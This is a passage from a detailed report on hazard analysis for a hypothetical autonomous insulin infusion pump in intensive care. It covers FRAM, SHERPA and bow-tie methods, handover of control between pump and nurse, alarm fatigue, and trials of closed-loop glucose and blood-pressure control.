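### FRAM: what staff do when the prescription is incomplete

*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) began with ordinary work on the unit, before any new pump arrives. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describes work-as-done, meaning how people carry out clinical work in practice rather than how procedures prescribe it.

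Analysts first break the work into functions, such as ordering a drug or checking a syringe. The Derby model has 38 functions. Analysts describe each function by six aspects: the input that starts it, its output, the preconditions that must hold, the resources it uses, the time available and whatever controls it. Then they link the functions. For example, a prescription is the output of the doctor's decision and controls how the nurse sets the pump. Finally, they ask how each function varies from day to day and how that variation affects the others. "Resonance" occurs when several ordinary variations, each harmless alone, combine to produce a large effect.

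The procedure requires a complete written prescription before a nurse gives a drug. In practice the order is often spoken, late or incomplete, and staff have good reasons for this. A doctor who is putting a line into a very sick patient gives orders aloud and does the paperwork afterwards. If an infusion is about to run out while the doctor is on another ward, the nurse continues it and gets the order later. If an order says only "fluids", the nurse decides whether the missing details matter enough to interrupt the doctor, based on the drug, the urgency and how far away the doctor is. For high-risk drugs, two nurses should hear a spoken order.

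Double checks vary too. A second nurse should check the drug, the prescription and the patient before the infusion starts. But nurses are also supposed to stay with their own patients, so they cannot always follow both rules. They often check together because a fully independent check takes longer. Sometimes they check after the infusion has started, or not at all. A nurse who feels uneasy about a new colleague or a dangerous drug will insist on a more thorough check.

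Furniss and colleagues avoid calling these variations good or bad. This helps to find out why people do things, but some variations go wrong. In the study of 16 trusts, nurses corrected several inaccurate prescriptions before giving the drug, but one nurse mistook an unusual antibiotic prescription for an error.

Designing the pump to enforce the written procedure could therefore create a hazard. Furniss and colleagues warn that blocking every drug until someone has written a formal prescription could be disastrous in an emergency. Sujan and colleagues suggest that the pump should require an electronic order but let the nurse override this requirement, and then send the doctor reminders. That seems sensible, although staff who already bypass drug libraries might come to use the override routinely.

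The analysis also considers the patient's other infusions, which compete with insulin for intravenous access. A patient in the unit may receive 10 to 20 infusions at once through a limited number of lines, and some drugs cannot share a line. Nurses keep revising which drugs take priority, and insulin moves up when glucose suddenly rises. When a patient goes for a scan, staff disconnect everything except the most critical drugs. An autonomous pump would have to handle these interruptions. If its sensor kept recording while the insulin was off, the software could adapt as if the patient did not respond to insulin, and then set too high a rate once the nurse reconnected it.

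### SHERPA: the right label on the wrong syringe

Analysts using the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) start from the correct procedure and look for ways people might depart from it. They divide a task into steps, and divide those again until they reach single operations such as "scan the syringe". They classify each operation, for example as an action, a check or a selection, and work through a standard list of ways that type can fail. A nurse might omit an action, do it too late or do the right thing to the wrong object. For each credible error, the analysts record the consequence, the likelihood, any later step that would catch it and a possible remedy.

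In Derby, a consultant anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist contributed to the analysis. The team analysed the current process, then mapped the process with an autonomous pump.

One error the project considered was an insulin label stuck on a syringe of another drug. The barcode identifies only the label, so the scan matches the prescription and every automatic check passes. A nurse at level 1 can also miss the mistake, but that nurse handles the syringe, presses the start button and later sees the blood results, and may wonder why the glucose is not falling.

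The level 5 pump could make matters worse. Suppose the syringe labelled as insulin contains noradrenaline, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels). The patient's glucose stays high because no insulin is reaching the blood. The software responds as it would to any patient who needs more insulin, by raising the rate until it reaches its limit. That limit is also set for insulin, because the pump selected it from the same label.

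One remedy is to prepare syringes away from the bedside, and the Derby unit already buys its insulin ready to administer. This reduces variation on the ward, but it also moves labelling outside the scope of a bedside analysis, to a place where one mistake could affect a whole batch.

Analysts using FRAM would probably not have listed this error, because Furniss and colleagues intentionally excluded failures such as doing the right action on the wrong object. SHERPA's weakness is that it needs a correct procedure to compare people's actions with, so it counts insulin given before the prescription as an action at the wrong time. The obvious remedy is to make the pump refuse, but the FRAM analysis shows why that is dangerous.

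### Bow-tie analysis: a pump that exceeds its authority

The project's third method was NHS Digital's approach to hazard analysis, which uses bow-tie diagrams to meet the NHS standards for health software. Each diagram shows the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left and its harms on the right. Analysts draw the barriers on the lines between them and then score the risk.

One cause the team considered was the pump's software wrongly treating actions outside clinical guidelines as permitted. This fault is realistic at level 5, where the software starts from the guidelines and may modify them as it learns how the patient responds, so somebody has to set a limit on the changes. A configuration mistake or a software update could change that limit even if nobody at the bedside makes a mistake.

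A simplified bow tie for this fault might read as follows:

- Cause: The software applies its own dosing rule where it has permission only to follow the guideline.
- Barriers before the hazard: A fixed maximum rate, and a check that compares each new rate with the guideline.
- Hazard: Insulin flows faster than the patient needs.
- Barriers after the hazard: A low-glucose alarm, and a nurse who stops the pump and gives glucose.
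- Harm: Seizure, brain damage or death.

These barriers may not be independent of the cause. In the project's scenario, the pump selects its own hard and soft limits. If the fault that moves the guideline boundary also affects how the pump selects those limits, the first barrier fails along with the software it was supposed to limit. A maximum rate stored in separate hardware would avoid this problem.

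The fault is easy to miss with the other two methods. SHERPA focuses on human tasks, and no human performs this one. The FRAM model describes how the unit works now, when no pump has any authority to exceed. Bow-tie analysis also feeds directly into the hazard log and risk scores that a safety case needs. But the diagram gives each cause its own line to the hazard, so it shows little of how a late prescription, a hurried check and a busy doctor might combine. The likelihood score for a fault in software that nobody has built can only be an informed guess.

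### Why the whole care pathway matters

An analysis of the pump alone would miss hazards from ordinary events, such as a prescription written late. Suppose a doctor at the bedside tells a nurse to give a steroid, which raises blood glucose, and writes the prescription an hour later. The level 2 pump calls the nurse only for factors recorded in the system. The steroid is missing from the system for that hour, so the nurse gets no warning that the insulin protocol may fail. The level 5 pump uses the same incomplete record to select its protocol.

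Every device in this example works as specified, and the doctor and nurse have acted sensibly. An analyst using FRAM would explain why the record is late but would have no score for how much the delay matters. An analyst using SHERPA would identify the late entry and probably recommend preventing it. A bow tie could show both the cause and the missing barrier, provided that someone involved in the analysis knew that steroids are sometimes given before they are recorded. A manufacturer that analysed only the pump would simply assume that the record was up to date.

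For these reasons, the project recommended analysing hazards across the whole care pathway, from the decision to treat to monitoring the patient. According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, the team also asked developers to design for the variation in how people work. The examples support the first recommendation well. The label goes on before the syringe reaches the pump, and the hazard of the missing steroid depends on what the doctor does next. The pump's excessive authority is a software fault, but it also depends partly on who in the hospital sets the limits.

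Analysing the whole pathway takes more work, however. The FRAM analysis of one unit took roughly monthly meetings from September 2018 to May 2019, and other units will have different habits, staffing and equipment. A manufacturer that sells to 100 hospitals cannot repeat this at each one, so part of the work belongs in each hospital's own safety case.

### Checking the experts against hospital records

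All three methods rely on people to think of the hazards. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning*, propose checking these predicted hazards against hospital data. In their framework, machine learning is a tool for the safety analyst and does not control treatment.

Experts first analyse the official pathway and predict the causes of medication errors. Analysts then turn the causes, hazards and effects into variables, such as staffing or a late dose, and check the records for the predicted links. Jia and colleagues call the resulting picture "work-as-observed". Where it differs from the prediction, the hospital revises the safety case, changes the pathway or improves how it collects data, and then repeats the process.

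Their case study concerns patients having chest surgery, for whom errors with beta-blockers (drugs that slow the heart) can allow a dangerous irregular rhythm. They use two techniques. Process mining reconstructs the order of events from time stamps, and could show how often a drug precedes its prescription. The other technique learns a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from the variables on which its probability directly depends, called its parents. The network represents the probability of any combination of values as a product:

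P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The learning program searches for the arrangement of arrows that best fits the records.

An invented example shows how this could correct an expert. Suppose that 8 per cent of night-time changes to insulin rates are late, compared with 2 per cent of daytime changes, whatever the staffing. On short-staffed shifts, 90 per cent of changes happen at night, compared with 20 per cent on full shifts. As a result, 7.4 per cent of changes are late on short-staffed shifts (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) and 3.2 per cent on full ones (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2), and staff believe that short staffing causes the delays. The time of day accounts for the entire difference, so a learned network should have an arrow from night to lateness and none from staffing. Adding nurses to the day shift would not help.

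Jia and colleagues say they aim to discover the actual causes of error, but such data usually can't establish them. Several networks with arrows in different directions can fit the same records equally well, and an unrecorded factor can create a link between two variables that do not affect each other. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the analysis depends on the quality of the data.

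This limitation is serious in a unit like Derby's, which wrote prescriptions on paper and recorded double checks as signatures when Furniss and colleagues studied it. An electronic record of infused volumes would contain neither the spoken order nor its time. Digitising the charts would not show whether the second nurse had recalculated the dose or glanced across from the next bed, because the signatures would look the same. The method is therefore better for testing the causes that experts have listed than for replacing their knowledge of the ward.

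### One unit and a pump that did not exist

SAM's description of current practice comes from a single unit, and Furniss and colleagues say that comparing it with others would have been useful. They also saw less of the work directly than the term "work-as-done" suggests. The non-clinical members went on two walks through the process and watched demonstrations of the equipment, but most of the information came from meetings with clinicians on the project team, mainly one nurse. A nurse's account of how colleagues check syringes is a much better guide to practice than the official procedure, but observers on several night shifts might have found habits that nobody mentioned.

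The project did not follow the usual route for research on patients and staff. The Health Research Authority's *Safety assurance of autonomous IV medication management systems (SAM)* records that an ethics committee gave the study an unfavourable opinion in November 2018. Furniss and colleagues describe their part as service improvement, with local hospital approval, in which every author was both a participant and an investigator. The clinicians who supplied the evidence therefore also helped to interpret it. This probably made the analysis better informed, but it left nobody independent to point out anything the team might have misunderstood about the unit.

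The team had no autonomous pump to observe. The original plan was to assess a prototype running on simulated data, and the published scenarios describe a future device. Closed-loop insulin systems for diabetes exist, but Mamdani and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no AI algorithm built into a smart infusion pump. Nobody can therefore check the predicted hazards against real incidents, and Jia and colleagues' proposed method cannot help until there are records of such a pump in use. Insulin is also a relatively easy case. The team chose it partly for its simple protocol, and a pump that controlled blood pressure would leave much less time to notice a mistake.

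It is also hard to say which of the three methods is best. The SAM team used all of them on the same problem, and people who have spent months discussing spoken orders will remember them when they draw a bow tie. A hazard that first appears in the last analysis may have been found as much because of the earlier discussions as because of the method. Separate teams would avoid this, but they would differ in experience and might work with different nurses. Having a second team use the methods in reverse order would help to measure the effect of learning, but it would require another long series of meetings. Counting the hazards would not show which method is best either, because FRAM does not produce a list of failures and a long list may contain many trivial ones. The reason to use several methods is that each one brought out particular hazards, such as the mislabelled syringe, and a hospital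 can judge those for itself.

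## Handing control between the pump and the nurse

In the bow-tie diagram for the overdose hazard, the last barrier before harm is a nurse who stops the pump. A nurse supervising a pump that adjusts itself may be less able to help than one who has been setting the rate by hand. One nurse at the Derby hospital told Sujan and colleagues that looking at the pumps was part of assessing the patient, so a pump that adjusted itself would save only seconds.

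A nurse who raises a patient's insulin for the third time in a night has read three glucose results and seen that the first two increases did not work. The nurse has also stood beside the patient three times and might have noticed sweating or a loose line. If the pump makes the same three changes, nobody has to read the results or go to the bedside.

The nurse loses situation awareness, which consists of noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. At the bedside, this could mean seeing a glucose of 13 mmol/L, recognising that it is 13 despite a high insulin rate, and expecting 15 within the hour. A screen can easily show the current glucose, but understanding it and predicting the next value depend on the history, which a nurse who made the rate changes already knows. Sujan and colleagues also describe awareness as spread across people and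 machines. The pump has every reading from the night, but perhaps only the nurse knows that the liquid feed stopped when the patient vomited.

Nurses could also lose practice. Staff told Sujan and colleagues that they had seen co-workers' skills deteriorate after earlier systems were introduced. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases, which they must handle under time pressure and with less experience than before. The Derby unit has about 100 nurses. If eight of its patients were on autonomous pumps and each pump needed help once a week, there would be 416 handovers a year. Each nurse would handle about four a year, which may be less practice than a nurse gets in one shift of adjusting insulin by hand.

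### When, to whom, what and how

The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* divides the design of a handover into four questions: when to hand over, to whom, what to hand over and how. The SAM project wrote the guidance.

Timing the handover is hardest, because the pump has to predict its own failure while there is still time to act. Sujan and colleagues interviewed a member of staff who described a patient whose insulin was at the top of the planned range, 4 ml an hour, and whose glucose had stayed at 25 for 15 minutes. The pump would have to determine whether to raise the rate to 6, 8 or 12 ml an hour, and when to report that something is wrong.

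Dose limits can help determine when the pump should hand control to the nurse. In *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*, Waterson and Bedner (2019) studied pumps with soft and hard limits. A clinician can override the warning at a soft limit but must enter a safer dose at a hard limit. A cautious design would let an autonomous pump act alone below the soft limit, require a nurse's agreement for doses between the soft and hard limits, and never let the pump exceed the hard limit.

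The pump should usually call the patient's own nurse, but that nurse may be on a break or at another bed, so it also needs a second and third person to call. In York's example, the pump puts an alert on the electronic record, sounds an alarm and requests that the nurse take over. The nurse can then read the reason for the alert, the history of the pump's insulin management and its projection. The log should also show what information the pump lacks, such as whether anyone has changed the feed. A button for accepting control would also help, because without one, two nurses could each assume the other had taken over.

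York's example ends when the nurse acts. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines terms for the other parts of the design. Entrance criteria are the information that a device needs before an automated mode begins, and exit criteria are what it communicates when that mode is ending. A fallback mode is the state the device enters when it stops operating because of a detected fault. The guidance also defines loss of situational awareness and skill degradation, so manufacturers have notice of both risks. However, it gives no specific recommendations on machine learning and asks manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency.

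### Ten minutes without an answer

In this invented example, the glucose target is 6 to 10 mmol/L. The pump may give up to 6 units of insulin an hour on its own and up to 8 with a nurse's agreement. It alerts the nurse if it predicts that glucose will reach 15 mmol/L within an hour.

| Time | Glucose (mmol/L) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 12.0 | The pump raises the rate from 5 to 6 units an hour, its soft limit |
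| 02:30 | 13.2 | Glucose is still rising by 0.04 a minute and would reach 15 at 03:15. The pump alerts the patient's nurse and holds the rate at 6 |
| 02:35 | 13.4 | Nobody has answered, so the pump also alerts the nurse in charge |
| 02:40 | 13.6 | The patient's nurse returns from turning another patient, accepts control and opens the log |
| 02:45 | 13.8 | The nurse finds insulin leaking from a loose connection, tightens it and sets 4 units an hour from the unit's written table |
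| 04:00 | 12.4 | Three readings in a row have fallen and a laboratory sample agrees with the sensor. The nurse puts the pump back in control |

The ten-minute delay raises glucose by 0.4 mmol/L, which is tolerable. Holding the rate steady is important because little of the insulin was reaching the patient. If the pump had increased the rate to 8 units while it waited, tightening the connection would have delivered the full 8 to a patient who might have needed 4. The log also helps, because a dose increase with no response at all suggests a problem with the line or the syringe.

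The pump also needs conditions for resuming control. It should not learn from the 45 minutes or more when insulin seemed to have no effect. If it resumed as soon as the nurse closed the log, it might raise the rate and alert the nurse again within the hour.

Holding the insulin rate would be dangerous when glucose is falling. The predictor in the earlier AMLAS example forecasts 30 minutes ahead, and in a bad fall glucose drops by 0.05 mmol/L a minute, so the alert for the lower limit of 4 mmol/L sounds at 5.5. If the nurse takes ten minutes to arrive and five to read the log, and the insulin already given works for another 20, the patient's glucose reaches 5.5 − 0.05 × 35 = 3.75 mmol/L, which is below the limit. The pump therefore has to stop the insulin before calling the nurse.

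Stopping the pump could be the worst choice for noradrenaline, which has a half-life of two to three minutes in the blood, according to Waterson and Bedner. Ten minutes after the pump stopped, between 3 and 10 per cent of the drug would remain, and the patient's blood pressure could collapse. A designer therefore has to choose the fallback separately for each drug and, for insulin, for each direction of failure.

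### Problems that the pump may not detect

The timeline depends on the pump detecting that it is failing. In another of York's examples, a patient with sepsis needs tighter glucose control than usual. The pump has managed septic patients before but does not detect the need this time. If its target is 6 to 10 and the doctors want 6 to 8, a steady 9.5 is within the pump's target and triggers no alert. York proposes explaining the pump's decisions to a clinician trained to spot inappropriate behaviour, which works only if the clinician checks the explanations even when everything seems normal.

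A simpler barrier would be an entrance criterion that requires a nurse to confirm the target before the pump starts, though staff might still accept the default. In *Clinical Alarms in Intensive Care Units*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2016) found that nurses had adjusted the monitors' alarm limits to the patient's condition in only 9 of 48 cases. The factory or system default still applied in 17 cases, and the nurse had kept the previous shift's settings in 22.

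The override that SAM suggested for spoken orders is also a handover from nurse to pump, but the pump starts without the information that an electronic order would have contained. It would be safer to keep the pump at a fixed rate until the electronic order arrives. The nurse should also record the reason for the override, because the nurse on the next shift will not have heard the conversation.

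In York's last example, a pump follows a sliding scale, a table of insulin rates for different glucose levels, and also selects which scale to use. It assigns a probability of 70 per cent to changing the patient's scale and 30 per cent to keeping it. The pump makes the change and shows an "uncertainty marker" to alert the clinician.

Those percentages are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 70 of every 100 changes marked 70 per cent prove correct. Even then, acting on the more likely option may be wrong. Suppose the new scale gives more insulin, and a needless increase is five times as harmful as a needless delay. Changing to it has an expected harm of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, while keeping the old scale has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the pump should keep the old scale. It should change only when the probability p that the change is correct satisfies p > 5(1 − p), which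 means p must be above about 83 per cent. The marker also gives the nurse the awkward task of deciding whether to reverse a dose change that the pump has already made. Asking the nurse before the change would be clearer, but every question adds an interruption.

### The alarms already in the room

Intensive care units already have many interruptions. In 2014, Cho and colleagues observed five units in Korea, watching one randomly chosen bed for an hour at a time. They counted 2,184 alarms in 48 patient-hours, or 45.5 an hour for each patient, and classed 63.8 per cent as false. At that rate, the same bed would produce seven or eight other alarms during the ten unanswered minutes in the example.

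According to figures cited by Mamdani and colleagues, infusion pumps account for 9.6 per cent of this burden, and 7.6 per cent of pump alarms were valid, compared with 36.2 per cent of alarms from all devices. This works out at about four pump alarms per patient-hour, with one valid pump alarm about every three hours.

The 7.6 per cent may be too pessimistic. Cho and colleagues counted technical faults, such as a detached sensor, as false alarms. A blocked infusion line might count as a technical fault too, but it still stops the drug. Definitions probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research with a similar alarm rate, about 40 per patient-hour, in which 70.8 per cent of alarms were valid. The setting also matters. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, recorded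 only 10.6 alarms an hour in a Brazilian coronary care unit, nearly half of them from pumps, ventilators and other equipment besides monitors.

Nurses are clearer that frequent false alarms reduce attention. The nurses Cho and colleagues surveyed ranked this first among nine obstacles to managing alarms. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey of 92 nursing staff in São Paulo, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians reported the same problem. Both surveys collected opinions and did not measure attention.

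Waterson and Bedner measured responses directly, from the logs of 1,183 European pumps. They report 4.50 alarms per infusion in critical care, compared with 1.39 across whole hospitals. The critical care figure is an unweighted average across four types of unit, one of which had only 904 infusions. Dividing all critical care alarms by all critical care infusions gives about 2.5, still well above the hospital figure.

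Response times are more reassuring. When an alarm interrupted an infusion of any of four short-acting heart and blood pressure drugs, staff in general intensive care restarted it in a median of 7.5 seconds. The median in neonatal units was 17.5 seconds, but some responses took far longer. The paper's text describes delays of more than 13 minutes, although the longest in its table is 444 seconds, a little over seven minutes. In another study cited by Mamdani and colleagues, 8 per cent of pump alarms took more than four minutes to resolve. If handover alerts followed that pattern, about 33 of the 416 a year in the unit mentioned earlier would take that long. Ten minutes without a response is therefore a pessimistic case, but a designer cannot dismiss it.

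An autonomous pump would add few alerts to this total and might remove some, but nurses might not recognise the important ones. The pumps in Waterson and Bedner's study made the same sound for a given fault whatever the drug, so nurses could not tell a blocked antibiotic infusion from a blocked adrenaline infusion by ear. A request to take over needs its own sound or message. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* found that pump alerts added little to the burden on a neonatal unit as a whole but clustered around particular patients and infusions. An autonomous pump's alerts would probably be most frequent for the patients whose infusions it controls worst, and a nurse might start to dismiss its alerts for those patients.

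### What patients, staff, developers and regulators expected

Between May and November 2019, Sujan and colleagues interviewed 26 people about the imaginary insulin pump. Four were former intensive care patients and 13 were hospital staff, including nurses, pharmacists, educators and equipment managers. The others were five technology developers and four regulators, including people who write standards.

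The patients were mostly positive, and one thought people would accept whatever technology the NHS approved. All four valued the companionship of nurses, and one would have felt lost with machines alone, even knowing they were doing a good job. Staff hoped for fewer mistakes when they were tired or distracted, but they wanted to keep control through manual overrides, alerts and continuous feedback. One staff member feared that colleagues would trust a fully automated pump too much. A nurse also doubted that numbers were enough, because sometimes you can see that a patient is about to get worse. The FDA similarly asks manufacturers to identify where a device uses a single measurement in place of a comprehensive assessment.

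The patients want company and the staff want to stay informed, and both depend on the same bedside visits. If a hospital used the pump to give each nurse more patients, patients would have less company and staff would be less informed, even if the pump never made a dosing error.

Developers worried that clinicians would not trust software they did not understand. One compared the nurse's new role to monitoring a nuclear power plant from a control room. Developers also worried about getting data back from hospitals to improve the product, and there was no agreement on who owned the data or who would pay for them. Regulators wanted proof that a developer was competent, and one would ask for the rates and consequences of false positives and false negatives. For a handover alert, a false positive would be calling the nurse when there was no need, and a false negative would be failing to call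 when there was.

Several participants expected the pump's complete log to make incidents easier to investigate, but others asked who would suffer from it. A member of staff felt the clinician would end up responsible, and a developer thought clinicians would be held responsible almost by default unless they could prove they were not. One nurse imagined a patient dying because the pump had not delivered noradrenaline, and asked whether "the pump didn't tell me" would be an adequate answer at the coroner's court. "It's my pin number, it's still my patient," the nurse said, referring to a nurse's professional registration.

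The log in the worked example would show an alert at 02:30 and no answer until 02:40. It would not show that the nurse was turning a patient or that other alarms were sounding. A hospital needs records of these too if it wants to investigate fairly. Whoever is legally liable, staff who expect the log to be used against them have a reason to switch the pump to manual.

The interviews are good evidence of what people worry about but weaker evidence of how common each worry is, because Sujan and colleagues report themes, usually without saying how many people held each view. The patients and staff came from one hospital, and the interviews lasted 20 to 45 minutes. Nobody had used the pump, so a nurse who asked for more alerts might feel differently after working a night shift with them.

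### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training has the widest support. Participants wanted staff to keep their core skills and learn the limits of the software, and York's example of the septic patient depends on such training. Sujan and colleagues cite research in which tutorials and explanations improved people's understanding of a model and their performance with it. These results are encouraging but do not show that a nurse who takes over an insulin pump four times a year will do it well. Regular practice without the pump still seems worthwhile, because staff will have to manage without it whenever it breaks.

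Current pumps already have a manual override, and it would be reckless to leave it out of an autonomous one. There is evidence that staff use the freedom they have, since only 67 per cent of infusions in Waterson and Bedner's logs started from within the drug library. An override gives the nurse authority, but the nurse still needs to know what is wrong, and nobody has shown that an override on an autonomous pump improves handovers.

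The SAM team's proposal for AI specialist nurses rests on expert opinion. Such a nurse could train colleagues, review the pumps' logs and notice that one group of patients keeps needing help. Answering alerts at any hour would require someone in the post around the clock, which takes 168 hours a week, or about four and a half full-time nurses before allowing for holidays and sickness. A specialist who worked only in the daytime would not be available at 02:30, so the bedside nurse would still need to be able to take over.

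Some trials have tested the alarm system more directly. Waterson and Bedner cite a neonatal unit that introduced central monitoring of infusions and changed the ward environment. Alarms fell by 56 per cent, and reaction times to alarms for short-acting critical drugs fell by 31 per cent. The unit made both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. Another project, which used pump data to guide training and reset default alarm settings, reduced alarms per patient per day by only 2 per cent. Waterson and Bedner, who recommend central monitoring, both worked for Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps and software for connecting them.

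A hospital or manufacturer could test the handover before anyone builds the full pump. Nurses on a simulated ward could look after two patients while a mock pump raised alarms about a leaking line, a wrong syringe or a missed steroid. Half the nurses could receive the full log, and the rest only the alarm and the current reading. The researchers would measure how long each nurse took to find the cause and whether the first action was safe. The test should also include a pump failing without raising an alarm, since a nurse who responds perfectly to every alarm could still miss the septic patient.

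## Closed-loop drug delivery in use and on trial

Smart pumps in hospitals today check doses against a drug library but do not choose them. Some also exchange data with the electronic record, so that the doctor's order programs the pump and the pump sends back a record of what it has infused. Mamdani and colleagues estimated that only 9 to 15 per cent of US hospitals had such a link in 2021. Even with this link, many pumps receive no laboratory results or vital signs, so a pump infusing insulin may have no glucose reading to respond to.

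Hospitals also tend to set the library's limits wide. This accommodates unusual patients and reduces alarms, but it allows doses that are too high for most people. The paper's expert panel of pharmacists and informatics specialists from the United States and Canada named insulin as one of the drugs affected. The panel suggested using AI to identify the patients who need unusual doses, so that everyone else could have narrower limits.

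The panel said in March 2026 that it knew of no AI algorithm in a smart pump. In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven, none of which they describe as testing a hospital smart pump. This is consistent with the panel's statement but does not settle the matter, because a manufacturer could sell a smart pump with an AI algorithm without a randomised trial.

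The panel's statement also applies only to hospital pumps. Control-IQ, a wearable insulin pump system for people with diabetes, uses linear regression to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead, as Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*. They count this as a very simple data-driven learning algorithm.

### How a feedback controller works

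A closed loop repeats the same few steps for as long as it runs. Leelarathna, English and colleagues (2013), in *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements*, tested one in an intensive care unit in Cambridge. Their system worked as follows:

1. Measure: A sensor under the skin reported glucose every minute.
2. Predict: Equations for how the body handles glucose and insulin forecast the patient's glucose over the next 60 to 90 minutes.
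3. Compute: Every five minutes, the software calculated the insulin rate needed to reach the target. If glucose was low, it calculated a rate for dextrose, a sugar solution.
4. Limit: Fixed rules capped insulin at 50 units an hour and withheld it once glucose was more than 1.2 mmol/L below the target.
5. Deliver: Two syringe pumps infused the insulin and dextrose without anyone's approval.

Feedback corrects many errors at the next measurement. If the equations underestimate how much insulin a patient needs, glucose stays high and the insulin rate goes up. Feedback cannot correct for a faulty sensor, so the system also requested a blood sample every one to six hours, or every 30 minutes when the sensor reading was very low.

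Simpler controllers make no forecast. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller works from the error e, the gap between the target and the measurement:

rate = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of errors so far) + K₃ × (latest change in e)

Suppose a PID controller gives noradrenaline to keep blood pressure at 75 mmHg, takes a reading every minute, and has K₁ = 0.5, K₂ = 0.1 and K₃ = 0.2 (all figures are invented). After five readings of 67, the error is 8, the sum of the errors is 40 and the latest change is 0, so the rate is 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 micrograms a minute. If the next reading is 71, the rate becomes 2 + 4.4 − 0.8 = 5.6. The controller lowers the rate before the pressure reaches its target, which helps to prevent overshoot. A fuzzy-logic controller instead follows rules such as "if the pressure is slightly low and falling, raise the dose a little", and treats "slightly low" as a matter of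 degree.

People wrote these control laws, and an engineer can read them. The Cambridge system adapted to each patient by updating only two numbers, one of which was an estimate of the insulin rate that would keep glucose normal. Even the tiny neural network that Bagheri and colleagues built to predict glucose has 422 adjustable numbers, and none of them has a medical meaning by itself.

A learned component in the loop can make the forecast while a fixed control law computes the dose, or it can choose the dose directly, as a reinforcement learning policy does. The limits can remain conventional in either case.

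### Trials of fixed controllers

Leelarathna and colleagues randomised 27 critically ill adults to the closed loop or to the unit's written table of insulin rates for up to 48 hours, and analysed glucose control in 24. The 12 patients on the closed loop spent a median of 54.3 per cent of the time with glucose between 6 and 8 mmol/L, compared with 18.5 per cent for the 12 whose insulin was set from the table. No patient's glucose fell below 4 mmol/L, and there were no other adverse events.

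The main comparison overstates the closed loop's advantage because its target was 6 to 8 mmol/L, while the table's was 7 to 10. Time above 10 mmol/L is a fairer measure because both methods were meant to avoid it, and this was also lower with the closed loop (6.7 per cent against 26.8). The evidence on safety is weaker. None of the 12 patients had low glucose, but by the calculation used earlier for missed falls, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 22 per cent. A dedicated research nurse also handled all the study activities, so the trial did not test how an ordinary nurse with other patients would manage the system.

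Automated noradrenaline infusion has been through more trials, all of them small. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomised trials with a total of 215 patients. The controllers used PID, fuzzy logic or written rules, and the review describes none that learned from patient records. Compared with manual control, they increased the share of time that blood pressure was in its target range by 34 percentage points, which would be about 41 minutes in a two-hour trial. They reduced the share of time with low pressure by 18 points.

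Only three of these trials reported major adverse events. The pooled risk with a closed loop was 0.73 times the risk with manual control (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 3.44), so closed-loop control might prevent most major events or more than triple them. Most of the trials followed blood pressure only during an operation or for two to four hours afterwards. That is too short to cover many of the hazards in the SAM analysis, such as a change of shift or a trip to the scanner.

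The trial in septic shock lasted longer because the controller had to wean patients off noradrenaline completely. According to *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, patients came off the drug after a median of 28.5 hours with the controller and 57.5 hours when clinicians managed the dose. Part of the difference may be due to the controller's constant monitoring, since staff with other patients cannot reconsider the dose every few minutes.

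On general wards, closed-loop systems usually give insulin under the skin, where it acts more slowly than in a vein. *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support* (Boughton, Bally and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomised trial in Britain and Switzerland. *Closed-loop management of inpatient hyperglycemia* reports that, of the trial's 43 patients, those on the closed loop spent 68 per cent of the time in the target range, compared with 36 per cent on standard insulin, with no increase in low glucose. In a 2026 pilot with 49 surgical patients, *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery*, the figures were 76.4 and 61.2 per cent, and no patient had severely low glucose.

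These results do not apply directly to intensive care. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) covers only patients who are not critically ill. It advises against automated insulin delivery for patients whose impaired consciousness prevents them from taking part in their own diabetes care, which would exclude many patients on the Derby unit.

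The device closest to SAM's imagined pump is probably the STG-55, a bedside machine from the Japanese company Nikkiso. According to *Artificial pancreas*, it draws blood continuously and gives insulin or glucose according to the current glucose level and its rate of change. Surgeons have used it on patients with cancer of the oesophagus. *Effects of an artificial pancreas on postoperative inflammation* compared 27 such patients with 69 who had received conventional care earlier. The main analysis left out nine more patients whose glucose had exceeded 10 mmol/L despite the machine. That was reasonable for a study of how good glucose control affects inflammation, but a safety case would first have to account for those nine, who were a quarter of the patients treated with the machine.

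### Learned dosing, on patients and on records

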